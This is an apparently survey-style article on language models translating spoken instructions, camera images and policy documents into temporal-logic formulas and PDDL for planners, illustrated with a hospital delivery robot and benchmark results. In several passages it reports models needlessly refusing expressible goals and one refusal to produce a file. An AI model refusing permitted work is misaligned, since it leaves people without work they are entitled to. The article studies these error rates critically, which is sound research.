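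With this classifier, 93% to 98% of complete formulas were logically equivalent to the reference, but it had been trained on the same three domains. When the team held back some of the warehouse object names during training, accuracy on those names was 94%, but the F1 score, which accounts for both wrong and missed matches, was only 67%. A hospital that renames its wards or opens a new laboratory would need to test the classifier again.

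Large recent models still make many logical errors when the formulas get complicated. In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) generated 897 distinct formulas at random, turned them into English by fixed rules and had language models paraphrase the results. Claude Opus 4.7 was best at translating the English back into formulas, with 69% correct, and GPT-5.5 reached 67%. Accuracy fell as formulas grew larger and their temporal operators became more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less.

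The largest formulas in Bayat and colleagues' tests have 80 parts, far more than a nurse would put into an errand, so hospital speech is easier to translate than the average suggests. Opus 4.7 got 48% right on another set of instructions, for a vehicle moving among coloured regions. Bayat and colleagues attribute the lower score to the extra work of grounding, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the vehicle's world had only five colours. Some of the instructions were also peculiar. One example in the rewriting prompt requires a robot in the green region to always stay in the yellow region.

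The formal part of the pipeline found a controller for 97% of the correct translations that the software could process, and every controller satisfied its formula.

### Requests that the planner cannot express

Every instruction so far could be written as a formula, but some requests match no predicate. The request about the sleeping patients is one example, and the nurse's deadline was another until the designer added `noon_passed`.

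In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested how well six language models from 2025 translate goals into PDDL. They collected 90 goals from employees of their company, which uses planning to test video games. More than half of the goals came from people who had never written PDDL and couldn't see the domain models. The domain models could express only 45 of the goals, such as "Build a Radar and a Silo as player 1", but not the rest, such as "jump ten times". Each language model received the goal, the domain file and a list of objects, and had to write the goal in PDDL or explain why it couldn't.

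Six models were each tested on 90 goals and were right 92% to 96% of the time. The rounded scores in the published table imply that 33 of the 540 answers were wrong. In 27 of those, the model misjudged whether the domain could express the request. Eighteen were false positives, in which the model wrote a goal for a request that the domain couldn't express, and nine were false negatives, in which it refused a request that the domain could express. Only one answer had invalid syntax, which leaves about five wrong translations of expressible goals, out of 270 attempts.

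False positives are more dangerous than false negatives because, like a deleted constraint, they can pass without any failure report. If the planner has no notion of time and the module writes `(at samples lab)` anyway, the deadline is lost, and the nurse finds out only when the samples arrive at half past twelve. With a false negative, she gets a message while she is still standing beside the robot. She may be annoyed, but she can rephrase the request or carry the samples herself.

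An earlier version of the prompt produced many false positives, which Balyo and colleagues reduced by listing reasons why a goal might be inexpressible, such as a missing predicate or an ambiguous request. They also found that including the full problem file lowered accuracy when it contained many facts, so they included only the list of objects. Both changes are easy for a designer to copy.

For the inexpressible goals, any answer that declared the goal inexpressible was scored as correct, and nobody checked the explanation. The models gave a false positive on about 7% of these goals, but half of the test set was inexpressible by design. If one in 20 instructions in a hospital were inexpressible and the error rates stayed the same, 1,000 instructions would lead to about three false positives and 32 needless refusals. The test also covered only goals, and the planner's format had no separate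 place for constraints, so the test did not measure how well these models would have translated "keep out of any ward being cleaned".

### Prohibitions and everyday wording

Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested constraints in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*. Their benchmark, CoPE, adds one sentence to each problem in two familiar planning domains, stacking blocks and finding a coin in a house. The sentence may change the starting state or the goal, or restrict the actions or the states along the way. One constraint requires the robot to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. Another forbids stacks of more than one block at any time, which can leave the problem with no solution.

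The models wrote the complete planning problem, including the domain model. Adding a one-sentence constraint consistently lowered the share of correct plans and often halved it. Even the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, lost around 30%. The drop was larger in unfamiliar settings. When the researchers replaced all the names with nonsense words, the models still did well without constraints, but adding one cut their scores by two-thirds or more.

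The hospital files state the nurse's rule in a `:constraints` section, which is part of PDDL3, a later version of the language with notation for such rules. But the models did worse in PDDL3 than in ordinary PDDL, mainly because they made more syntax and compilation errors. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models saw little PDDL3 in training. In ordinary PDDL, the module would have to build the rule into the robot's actions, for instance by adding `(not (cleaning ?to))` to the preconditions of `move`. A designer who wants to keep PDDL3's clearer notation could write the constraint once by hand and let the model fill in only the ward.

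The wording of the rest of the problem also matters. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) described the same problems at three levels of naturalness, and the models again wrote both planning files. The most artificial version states every precondition and effect, almost word for word from the PDDL. The most natural version explains the rules as one person might explain them to another.

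| Correct plans out of 100 | Artificial wording | Natural wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, blocks | 89 | 60 |
| o3-mini, blocks | 94 | 68 |
| DeepSeek-R1, blocks | 84 | 81 |
| o3-mini, parcel delivery | 47 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1, parcel delivery | 64 | 9 |

Natural descriptions leave out what a listener would assume. People know that nothing is on top of the highest block in a stack, so they don't say that the block is "clear". The models often left that fact out of the file, and then the planner couldn't move the block.

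In the parcel tests, DeepSeek-R1 produced 64 problems that the planner could solve when the wording was artificial, and all 64 plans were correct. With natural wording, the planner could still solve 51, but only nine of the plans were correct. The other 42 were wrong and came with no error message. These models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may fill in more of the unstated facts. The comparison is still a reason to test a module on the words its users actually say.

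### Why the scores disagree

A designer who reads these studies side by side could conclude that translation is nearly solved or that it fails most of the time.

| Test | Input | What counts as correct | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and colleagues, skeletons | sentences from 43 templates, phrases already marked | formula equivalent to the reference | 100% |
| Balyo and colleagues | informal goals, half of them inexpressible | goal that an expert accepts, or a refusal | 96% |
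| Bayat and colleagues, main benchmark | paraphrases of random formulas | formula equivalent to the reference | 69% |

Some of the difference comes from vocabulary. Many of Balyo's goals in the standard planning domains already contain the planner's names, as in "Park car_05 at curb_5", so the model only has to copy them. In the VLTL-Bench warehouse, it has to recognise a wine glass from an indirect description. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports that when translations depend on context, only 28% of those from a purpose-built system were equivalent to the reference, compared with 7% to 15% for older general-purpose models such as GPT-4o.

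Templates make a test easier for a model trained on them. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) reports an average of 99.6% on older datasets after training on examples from each of them. A trained model can learn the habits of the people who wrote the reference formulas, including some that aren't evident from the English. VLTL-Bench translates one sentence of the form "If A holds and B holds next, then C holds in the step after that" with an "always" in front of the whole formula, although the sentence doesn't contain that word. Bayat and colleagues gave their models worked examples that include an if-then sentence whose formula has no outer "always".

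That may be one reason Claude Opus 4.7 got only 76% of the VLTL-Bench skeletons right in the test by Bayat and colleagues, while a much smaller trained model scored 100% in the original study. The two studies also count results differently. Bayat's figures are consistent with a test in which each of 42 formulas counts once, so one misunderstood convention lowers the score by more than two percentage points. In the hospital example, the convention determines whether "If a ward is being cleaned, keep out of it" applies throughout the errand or only at the start.

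Finally, the studies define success differently, and valid syntax is the weakest definition. NeuroNL2LTL produced valid syntax 94% of the time, and 86% of its formulas passed every automatic check for being well formed, satisfiable and non-trivial, but most of those formulas still had the wrong meaning. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a set of aids for small models raised Mistral-7B's rate of valid output from 10% to 93%, but its rate of correct meaning rose only from 7% to about 40%. The same gap appears in work on action rules. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, by Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, the better methods produced usable files about 93% of the time after corrections, but their preconditions scored only about 64% against the reference.

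Scoring the plan, as CoPE does, is stricter but can miss a dropped constraint. If the corridor were the faster route, the robot would avoid Ward 3 even if the translation had dropped the cleaning rule, and the test would record a success. Huang and colleagues examined 20 samples, found no such cases and called the rate negligible, but zero in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. Comparing formulas avoids the problem but requires a reference formula known to be correct.

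Bayat and colleagues reviewed only paraphrases that every model had failed on, and rewrote 29% of all the paraphrases in the benchmark. The average score rose by 9 to 11 percentage points, so a good part of the apparent model error had come from faulty paraphrases. Because the review left out paraphrases that any model had got right, it could raise scores but not lower them.

### Instructions with more than one right formula

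Rewriting a bad paraphrase works when somebody knows the intended formula, but a real instruction may not come with one. Grammatically, the nurse's "before noon" could set a deadline for the samples, limit the prohibition to the morning, or pick out the wards due for cleaning before noon. A colleague who knows that the lab's courier leaves at noon would guess the deadline. A benchmark with one reference formula would mark two of the three readings wrong.

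A program can prove that "always not $p$" and "not eventually $p$" are two ways to write the same meaning, but no program can prove which of two different meanings the nurse had in mind.

Sometimes she had neither in mind. Suppose the robot is already in Ward 3 when the cleaners arrive. Write $\mathit{in}$ for "the robot is in Ward 3" and $\mathit{cl}$ for "cleaning is under way there". "Keep out" could mean either of these:

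$$\Box\neg(\mathit{in} \wedge \mathit{cl})$$

$$\Box\big((\neg\mathit{in} \wedge \bigcirc\mathit{cl}) \Rightarrow \bigcirc\neg\mathit{in}\big)$$

The first formula forbids the robot to be in the ward during cleaning, so if it is already inside, it breaks the rule the moment cleaning starts. The second only forbids it to *enter* during cleaning, so it may finish crossing or stay all morning. The formulas give the same result on most errands. The nurse has probably never thought about the case where they differ, so she has no existing answer for a model to find, though a more capable model might better guess what she would say.

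Balyo and colleagues included one deliberately ambiguous goal, "build an army of 5 tanks", in a game with more than one kind of tank. They prompted models to treat ambiguous requests like inexpressible ones and reply that the goal "cannot be expressed". That is safer than picking a tank at random, but it wrongly suggests that the domain model has to change, when the user only has to say which kind of tank she means. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous constraints for future work, so CoPE doesn't measure how models handle them.

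When a module must return exactly one formula, its output doesn't show that the instruction had other plausible readings. The module could instead return every plausible reading, and the planner could look for a plan that satisfies all of them. If the robot takes the corridor and arrives at 11:40, it meets the deadline and stays out of every ward. This satisfies all three readings of "before noon", so nobody needs to interrupt the nurse. If the corridor is closed, the readings may require different plans, and then it is worth asking her which reading she meant. This approach only works if the module includes the intended reading, which it may fail to do.

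## Translating camera images into facts

A nurse can explain what she meant by "before noon", but she may not know whether somebody is mopping Ward 3. The planner needs that fact in its starting state, and a camera may be the only source. In that case, the interpretation module has to turn the camera's images into entries such as `(cleaning ward3)`. A wrong or missing entry is a belief error.

### One yes-no question for each fact

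The usual method is to ask a vision-language model a yes-no question about every fact that could be true. Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), in *ViPlan*, use a typical version:

1. A program combines every predicate with every suitable object, and a template turns each combination into a question. `(holding bowl)` becomes "Is the agent holding a bowl?"
2. The model answers each question from the current image, and its answers become the starting state.
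3. A symbolic planner looks for a plan.
4. Before each action, the model answers questions about the preconditions. After the action, it answers questions about the effects from a new image.
5. If an answer differs from what the planner expected, the program asks all the questions again and the planner makes a new plan.

The last step repeats every question because a failed action can change more than the domain model predicts. For example, a robot that fumbles one bowl may knock over another. The number of questions grows quickly, and six blocks in four columns already produce 84, not counting pairs of a block or column with itself.

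A person writes the templates, and the wording of the templates helps determine what each predicate means. For example, a cleaner who is only emptying the bins counts towards a yes for "Is anyone cleaning Ward 3?" but not for "Is the floor of Ward 3 wet?"

This method removes one danger of the closed-world assumption. When a model writes the starting state freely, a fact may be missing because the model skipped it. With this method, every fact on the list gets an explicit yes or no. But the image may not contain the answer. Suppose the hospital robot is waiting at the nurses' station, with the door of Ward 3 in view.

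| Fact | Question | What the image can show |
|---|---|---|
| `(at samples station)` | Are the blood samples at the nurses' station? | a rack of tubes, but not whose blood it is unless the label is legible |
| `(robot_at ward3)` | Is the robot in Ward 3? | the surroundings, which may look the same in another ward |
| `(cleaning ward3)` | Is anyone cleaning Ward 3? | a sign or a mop near the door, but not the far end of the ward |
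| `(link ward3 lab)` | Does Ward 3 lead to the lab? | nothing useful |
| `(confirmed_clear ward3)` | Has a cleaner signed Ward 3 off? | nothing, because the answer is in a record |

Ordinary code can take the links and the robot's position from the map and the sign-off from the cleaners' records, so the model should never get those questions. It is harder to establish whether anyone is cleaning. The prompt that Merler and colleagues use allows only "Yes" or "No", so the model has to answer even if the image shows only a closed door. A "No" may mean that the whole ward is visible and nobody is cleaning, or only that there is no cleaner in the picture. In both cases, the starting state lacks the same fact about cleaning.

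### Blocks and households

Merler and colleagues built their benchmark to compare this method with a simpler one, in which the vision-language model chooses the actions directly from the image. The benchmark has two domains with 75 tasks each, divided into three levels of difficulty. In Blocksworld, the images are photorealistic renderings of coloured blocks in columns, and everything is visible. In the household domain, a simulated robot sorts books, packs food or puts away groceries. It can see only part of its surroundings at any time.

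Both methods work in a closed loop, so they can change the plan after each new image. The team screened 21 open models and ran the full comparison on the best five, with four variants of each method.

| Tasks solved | Blocks: easy | medium | hard | Household: easy | medium | hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers questions, planner plans | 67% | 47% | 24% | 11% | 1% | 3% |
| Model plans directly | 22% | 6% | 1% | 58% | 27% | 18% |

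On average, the question method solved 46% of the Blocksworld tasks and direct planning solved 9%. Direct planning did better on the household tasks, solving 34% compared with 5% for the question method.

Merler and colleagues confirmed that the symbolic planner could solve every household task when it had the true state from the simulator. When the model's answers replaced the true state, the planner solved almost none of them, so the weak point was the model's answers rather than the planner.

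The questions about blocks were much easier. The stronger models were nearly perfect at judging whether one column is left of another or one block is on another. They did worse on `clear`, which is true when a block is the topmost in its column, and some weaker models scored close to chance. A designer could avoid that question by having code infer that a block is clear if no other block is on it. This only makes sense if the answers about `on` are reliable, because the result would depend on several of them.

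In the household, GPT-5.2 gave the following shares of correct answers.

| Predicate | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| `holding` | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| `ontop` | 84% | 94% | 94% |
| `inside` | 67% | 94% | 88% |
| `nextto` | 52% | 64% | 73% |
| `open` | 59% | 53% | 53% |
| `reachable` | 49% | 42% | 63% |

Merler and colleagues attribute the low scores to ambiguity. That is a good explanation for `nextto` and `reachable`, since people would also disagree about how close "next to" is. It is less convincing for `open`, because a drawer is usually either open or shut. The scores may also count the same mistake more than once, because a stuck robot can send the model the same question about the same scene many times. Even so, answers about drawers that are barely better than chance are of little use to a planner, because a run can need up to 120 answers and a single wrong one can make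 it fail.

### How much did direct planning depend on the image?

Direct planning did better in the household, but not necessarily because the model got more information from the images. Merler and colleagues replaced every image given to InternVL3.5 38B, the best of the open models, with a blank one. Its direct planning score fell from 16% to 4% in Blocksworld but stayed at 24% in the household. The question method fell to zero in both domains, as expected without visual information.

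The overall success rate stayed at 24% because opposite changes cancelled out. Without images, the model solved more of the easy household tasks (64% instead of 44%) but none of the hard ones, where it had solved 20%. The test covered only one model and 25 tasks per level, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But it does show that the model could do a lot of the household work from text, which included the goal, the action descriptions, the results of earlier actions and a description of the objects out of view.

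Direct planning can also recover from a wrong guess. If the model wrongly guesses that a drawer is closed and tries to open it, the simulator rejects the action and the model can try something else. A symbolic planner with a wrong fact in its state may find no plan. The benchmark counts completed tasks and doesn't penalise illegal attempts, which suits a method that learns by trial and error, but a hospital can't let a robot learn about wet floors that way.

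Step-by-step reasoning, in which a model writes out its thinking before it answers, did not consistently help the five open models. The question method's success rate fell from 47% to 44% in Blocksworld and rose from 4% to 6% in the household. When the models had to write a full plan in the household, reasoning lowered their average success rate from 39% to 23%. One model sometimes repeated itself until it reached its length limit, but raising that limit increased the average only to 26%.

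The finding does not hold for every model. Written reasoning raised GPT-4.1's success rate at direct planning in Blocksworld from 11% to 48%. The question method still did better, solving 75% with the same model without written reasoning.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 are eight months apart, but they scored about the same.

| Tasks solved, without written reasoning | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, Blocksworld | 75% | 69% |
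| Direct planning, Blocksworld | 11% | 13% |
| Questions, household | 5% | 5% |
| Direct planning, household | 59% | 55% |

Each model attempted each task once, and the household simulator is partly random, so differences of a few points are not meaningful. The team also chose the five open models by their scores on the same tasks, which may inflate their results. GPT-5.2 is from December 2025, and more recent models may do better at the household questions, but the similar scores of these two are a reason to test that before assuming it.

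### Which wrong answers stop the robot

A planner uses an action only if the action's preconditions are recorded as true, so a wrong answer can either rule out an action that would work or allow one that will fail. In one run, the model answered that an orange block was not at the top of its column, although it was. The planner then had no way to move the block and found no plan. In another run, the model answered that an open window was closed. The robot tried to open it, and the simulator rejected the action.

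That kind of mistake can repeat indefinitely, because the rejected action leaves the next image unchanged and Merler and colleagues had set the models to give the same output for the same input. When the researchers added the earlier answers to the prompt, with a note that one was probably wrong, success rates barely changed.

Both mistakes only make the robot fail a task, because the simulator leaves the world unchanged when it rejects an illegal action. Some illegal actions are also impossible in the real world, such as opening a window that is already open. But the nurse's rule exists only because people want it, and nothing physical keeps a robot out of a wet ward. The robot will drive in if the model wrongly outputs that nobody is cleaning.

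In the hospital files, the robot might never ask about cleaning again after the start, because the usual method repeats only questions about preconditions and effects, and the cleaning rule is in the `:constraints` section. To have the robot ask before it moves, the designer has to make the absence of cleaning a precondition of `move`.

Even then, the question comes up before the robot leaves the nurses' station, where its view of the ward is poor. The map needs an extra place, such as `ward3_door`, where the robot stops before it enters, so that the question comes up when the camera can see into the ward. If the answer is yes, the robot has to go back and use the corridor, which takes longer than choosing the corridor at the start.

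Image checks do catch real failures. In an early version of the benchmark, Merler and colleagues made 10% of the block moves fail at random. InternVL3.5 38B still solved about as many tasks as before, because its answers about the moves' effects revealed which moves had failed.

Guo, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *PLanAR*, found the same on a real robot arm. While the robot was putting three fruits into a bowl, a person took the second from its gripper and put it back on the table. Without checks, the robot carried on as if it still held the fruit, but with checks on preconditions and effects, it detected the loss, made a new plan and finished the job.

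The choice of model made a large difference in their tests. The table shows how often each model correctly determined whether an action's preconditions or effects held, and whether the final goal had been reached.

| Model | Preconditions and effects | Final goal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 94% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58% | 100% |

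With GPT-5.2 in every role, the robot almost never completed the sorting task. In a typical mistake, the model reported that the gripper was empty just after it had picked something up. This is safer than the opposite mistake, but it still keeps the robot from finishing. GPT-5.2's perfect score on final goals would not have revealed the problem, so a designer should test each kind of question separately.

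Gemini's scores look far better than any in the ViPlan household, but the questions it answered were also easier. Guo and colleagues' example stacking domain has four predicates, including `holding` and `clear`, and the camera has a good view of the table. GPT-5.2 also did well on `holding` in the household. It is therefore hard to tell how much of Gemini's success would carry over to questions about open drawers or half-visible wards.

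All these checks take time. For their longer tasks, Guo and colleagues turned off the checks on individual actions and kept only the one on the final goal. That was reasonable for measuring progress on a kitchen task, but in the hospital a robot could drive through a wet ward and still pass, because the final check would cover only whether the samples were at the lab.

### What is out of view

The household domain avoids the hardest part of partial observability. Merler and colleagues asked the model only about facts visible from the robot's position. They filled in the hidden ones from the simulator, or kept the old value if the last action couldn't have changed it. Both methods received this information, so the comparison is fair. But a hospital robot has no simulator, and it has to work out which facts it can't see.

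Keeping an old value is safe for only some facts. A book in a closed drawer stays there until someone opens the drawer, but a ward can go from dry to wet without the robot causing or seeing the change.

Objects can also hide each other within a single picture. A curtain around one bed can hide a cleaner, so an accurate description of the picture can be wrong about the ward. Guo and colleagues' robot has a second camera on its wrist for a closer look before it grasps something, and a mobile robot can drive to a better position. Either robot needs a signal that the first view was not enough, which a forced yes or no doesn't provide.

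Identical objects cause a different problem. If there are two racks of blood samples on the counter, the question "Is the robot holding the blood samples?" has no clear answer unless it specifies which rack. Merler and colleagues drew boxes around duplicate objects in the images, with labels such as "book_1" and "book_2", so that failing to tell identical objects apart would not count as an error. The hospital could put barcodes on the racks and large numbers on the ward doors for the camera to read.

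Some spatial relations appear to change with the viewpoint. Two trolleys can look adjacent from one end of a corridor when a side view would show that they are three metres apart. The model needs either a depth measurement or a rule for what "next to" means, and the rule has to match the planner's.

The planner's simplifications can also cause a mismatch. In the household domain model, driving to an object makes everything else unreachable, except the contents of an open container that the robot has driven to. If the robot drives to a bowl with an apple right beside it, a correct answer that the apple is reachable could contradict the expected effect and trigger a full round of new questions. The error would be in the domain model, although it would look like a mistake in perception.

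### Letting the model invent the predicates

In the systems described so far, people choose the predicates and the model has to use them. In *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model proposes the predicates. The method starts with a few demonstrations, each with images from before and after every skill, such as grasping or wiping. The model suggests facts that might matter, such as `NoObjectsOnTop` for a particular table. A program discards suggestions about objects that don't exist and generalises the rest, so that a fact about one table becomes a predicate for all tables.

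The model then labels every candidate in every image. A search procedure selects a small set of predicates that makes planning efficient and learns the action rules at the same time. It can drop predicates that are redundant or that the model labels unreliably. In ViPlan, the planner had to use `nextto` no matter how badly the model answered questions about it.

In one experiment, a robot learned from six human demonstrations of wiping a table and throwing things away. It then had to wipe a table in another room, where the eraser was in a bin, and put the eraser back afterwards. Nobody had demonstrated that sequence, which included emptying the bin to get at the eraser. Athalye and colleagues also report that their method succeeded more often in three simulated domains than the alternatives they tested.

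This works well for predicates that determine whether an action succeeds, but `cleaning` isn't one of them, because the robot can reach the lab through a wet ward as well as a dry one. The demonstrations contain only successful actions, and they don't show whether a person took the corridor because of a mop or because they preferred the corridor. A search that selects predicates for planning would probably drop `cleaning`. The designer should therefore write the safety predicates and their rules by hand, and let the model invent predicates for handling objects.

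Athalye and colleagues allow the answer "unknown", but their system treats it as false. That is safe for `confirmed_clear(ward3)` but not for `cleaning(ward3)`, so a designer who copies the method has to check which actions each safety predicate permits when it is false.

### Writing the whole starting state at once

A vision-language model can also write the complete starting state without a list of questions. Kudláčková (2026), in *Visual Task Modeling and Automated Planning for Humanoid Robots in Education*, tested this with photographs of sorting puzzles for pupils with autism. Each puzzle had three or four items, laid side by side so that none hid another. GPT-4o and GPT-5 each made one serious error in 60 attempts, a category that includes missing an object or misunderstanding the goal. GPT-4o also once refused to produce a file. GPT-5 took 41 to 86 seconds on average, depending on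 the puzzle, which would be a long delay for a robot waiting outside a hospital ward.

In all ten attempts at one puzzle, GPT-4o made the smaller mistake of calling a hexagon a pentagon. The plan usually still worked, because the model gave the wrong name to both the hexagonal piece and its slot. A consistent misreading can be harmless when every fact comes from the same photograph. But if the model misread the sign on Ward 3 as "Ward 8", its facts would not match a cleaning schedule that referred to Ward 3.

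Guo and colleagues also have the model write the whole planning problem, including the goal. The success rate was 92% for Gemini 3 Flash, 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 46% for GPT-5.2. Their later checks can catch a false fact in the file if an action depends on it. A cleaning notice missing from the file would go undetected unless the designer had made the absence of cleaning a precondition.

Writing a single file takes one request, while separate questions may take dozens. The model can also keep the facts in a single file consistent, whereas separate answers can contradict each other, for instance by placing the same block in two columns. But separate questions cover every fact on the list, including facts that the model would have left out of a file.

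Ye and colleagues use a vision-language model to write the objects, their states and the goal. As another way to limit errors, the model examines the images of each place separately and code records where each object is, so the model doesn't have to combine views from different rooms. They keep images on the map rather than a fixed written description because nobody can predict which details will matter. For example, an apple's freshness matters if someone wants to eat it, but not if it is for decoration.

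Their images are part of a map that someone made before the robot was deployed. A stored picture of Ward 3 can show where the beds are, but not whether anyone is mopping there now.

The map also leaves out places that don't seem relevant to the task. The system keeps the places mentioned or implied in the instruction and replaces the route between them with a single link and a travel time, unless the route has a closed door. For "Take the blood samples to the lab", it could keep only the nurses' station and the lab. If the shortest route runs through Ward 3 and has no closed doors, the planner would receive a 4-minute link that doesn't include the ward, so it couldn't apply the cleaning rule. A hospital using this design would have to mark every ward as a place the map must always keep.

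## Translating documents into rules and action models

Many of a hospital's standing rules are written in documents, such as the cleaning policy, an infection-control procedure or the robot's manual. An interpretation module can translate these into constraints and action rules before the robot starts work. This leaves more time for review than a spoken instruction usually does, but a mistake in the translation affects every errand until somebody corrects it.

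### From a clause to a rule

Suppose clause 4.2 of the cleaning policy reads: "Wards under deep cleaning are closed to all traffic except emergency deliveries." A careful translation takes five steps:

1. Split the text into numbered requirements with one condition each. Here, 4.2a closes wards under deep cleaning, and 4.2b exempts emergency deliveries.
2. Define a variable for each condition, with a description in ordinary language and a note of where its value comes from.
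3. Write each requirement as a formal rule, or as part of one.
4. Label every rule with the numbers of the requirements behind it.
5. Have a person compare the rules with the text.

For each ward $w$, the result is one rule, labelled "4.2a, 4.2b":

$$\Box\big((\mathit{robot\_at}(w) \wedge \mathit{deep\_cleaning}(w)) \Rightarrow \mathit{emergency}\big)$$

If the robot is in a ward under deep cleaning, its errand must be an emergency delivery. The rule leaves out visitors and trolleys, which "all traffic" also includes, because the planner controls only the robot.

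In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) distinguish two properties such a translation needs. *Coverage* means that at least one formal rule represents each relevant requirement. *Faithfulness* means that the requirements a rule cites justify it. A translation can have either one without the other. An empty file is faithful, since it contains no unjustified rule, but it covers nothing. A rule that bans the robot from every ward at all times enforces 4.2a, but the policy doesn't justify it.

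A program can use the labels to find any requirement without a rule and any rule without a requirement. But a label shows only that the translator linked a rule to a requirement, and the rule can still be wrong. Each mistake in the table below leaves a well-formed rule. The last row assumes that section 7 of the policy counts a ward as under deep cleaning until 30 minutes after the cleaners finish, so that the floor can dry.

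| Mistake | What the robot does | Effect | Would the labels reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| drops the exception | never enters a ward under deep cleaning | blocks work | yes, if 4.2b has its own number |
| treats any errand marked "urgent" as an emergency | takes routine samples through the ward | breaks safety | no |
| defines `emergency`, but nothing ever sets it | never enters a ward under deep cleaning | blocks work | no |
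| ignores the cross-reference to section 7 | enters as soon as the cleaners leave | breaks safety | only if the definition has its own number |

The undefined term "emergency" appears twice because it can cause two opposite errors. If no system records emergencies, the closed-world assumption makes the variable false and the exception never applies. If the module uses too broad a definition, the exception applies too often. The policy doesn't specify which errands qualify, so someone at the hospital has to decide.

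The verdict "blocks work" also applies only to this clause. A robot carrying blood for an emergency operation breaks no cleaning rule by taking the 7-minute corridor, but the delay could harm the patient, which is presumably why the exception exists.

The rule language may also have no way to express the drying period. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) describes a pipeline that turns policy text into machine-readable rules, but its compact language might not capture some constraints, such as those about time. The paper also warns that ambiguous or context-dependent wording can produce incomplete or incorrect rules.

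### Amazon's policy checker

Amazon Web Services sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, for companies whose chatbots answer questions about company policy. The service tests whether an answer follows from the policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and An, Bayless and colleagues published a later version under the same title in 2026.

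The service first translates the policy, which it does only once. It splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. A program then merges variables with similar descriptions. In the hospital, merging "cleaning" with "deep cleaning" would change which wards clause 4.2 closes. Optionally, people can then inspect the rules, in logic or in English built from fixed templates, and run test questions.

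The second translation happens each time the chatbot answers. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises $P$ and a conclusion $C$. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true together, compares the three versions. By default, all three have to support the same claim. If they do, the solver tests the claim against the policy rules $M$. The answer is "valid" if

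$$M \wedge P \models C$$

The other outcomes include "invalid", when the policy implies the opposite, and "satisfiable", when the answer could be true or false depending on unstated facts. The service can also report that the translations disagree, or that the policy's variables can't express the answer.

In one of the paper's examples, the solver caught a mistake that two Claude models from 2025 accepted. A park charges $50, with a low-season rate, a senior discount, a processing fee, a tax and credits that visitors can buy below face value. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly answers no. In the solver's counterexample, the visitor buys $15 of credit for $9, which brings the total to just under $35.34.

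### What "over 99% soundness" means

An and colleagues report soundness of over 99%. In logic, a sound method never proves anything false, but here the word refers to a measured rate:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong approvals}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

The test started from ConditionalQA, a set of questions about long documents whose answers hold only under stated conditions. The team created wrong answers by removing conditions, negating claims or merging contradictory conditions. The resulting set had 377 valid examples and 186 invalid ones. The service judged each example three times, for 1,689 decisions, using unvetted policy rules. It approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly.

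| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many of all decisions were wrong approvals? | 10 / 1,689 | 0.6% |
| How many of the bad answers did it approve? | 10 / 558 | 1.8% |
| How many of its approvals were wrong? | 10 / 179 | 5.6% |
| How many of the good answers did it approve? | 169 / 1,131 | 14.9% |

The 99.4% soundness comes from the first row. A customer who has just received an approved answer would care more about the third row, where about one approval in 18 was wrong. The service also failed to approve 85% of the good answers. A program that never approved anything would score 100% for soundness. An and colleagues acknowledge that a system can score higher on their measure by abstaining, so they also report recall, which is in the last row.

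Soundness also depends on how many invalid answers the test contains. Two-thirds of the examples were valid, and a valid answer can't lead to a wrong approval. If every answer had been invalid and the service had still approved 1.8% of them, soundness would have been 98.2%, below the team's target of 99%.

Requiring three matching translations reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but also reduced correct ones from 317 to 169. An ensemble of three language-model judgments, using no formal logic, made 366 correct approvals and 30 wrong ones when all three had to agree. The formal method approved fewer answers, but a similar share of its approvals were wrong (5.6%, compared with 7.6% for the ensemble).

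The solver's deductions are reliable, so the wrong approvals must come from the translations or from errors in the answer key. Agreement among three models gives some protection against a misread answer but none against a misread policy, because all three translations rely on the same policy rules. If those rules lacked the drying period, three perfect translations of "The robot may enter Ward 3 now" would all be wrongly approved.

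When the service doesn't approve an answer, the solver's output can help a language model revise it. On policies from six businesses that people had helped to refine, the share of approved answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of revision. The service itself judged the revised answers, so this doesn't show that they were all correct. Some outside evidence comes from 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable. After up to ten rounds, the service had approved an answer to one of them, while four competing methods had each approved answers to between 9 and 14.

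Amazon's own researchers ran these tests. Their extended version of ConditionalQA isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the main experiment exactly. The researchers note that mechanically altered answers may not resemble the mistakes language models make.

### What the human reviewers found

An and colleagues compared two versions of an airline's refund policy, one exactly as the translator produced it and one that people had revised over several hours. On 62 test items, revision reduced wrong approvals from two to zero and raised the share of good answers approved from 25% to 45.5%. Only about a third of the tests were held out from the revision, and 18 bad answers are too few to establish that the error rate is low.

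The problems the reviewers found are more informative than the scores. In one document, a rule denied refunds to anyone who did not take a flight that operated, and a later section listed exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline had refused to board. The translator wrote both rules without connecting them, so they contradicted each other when a question concerned such a passenger, and the service reported the situation as impossible.

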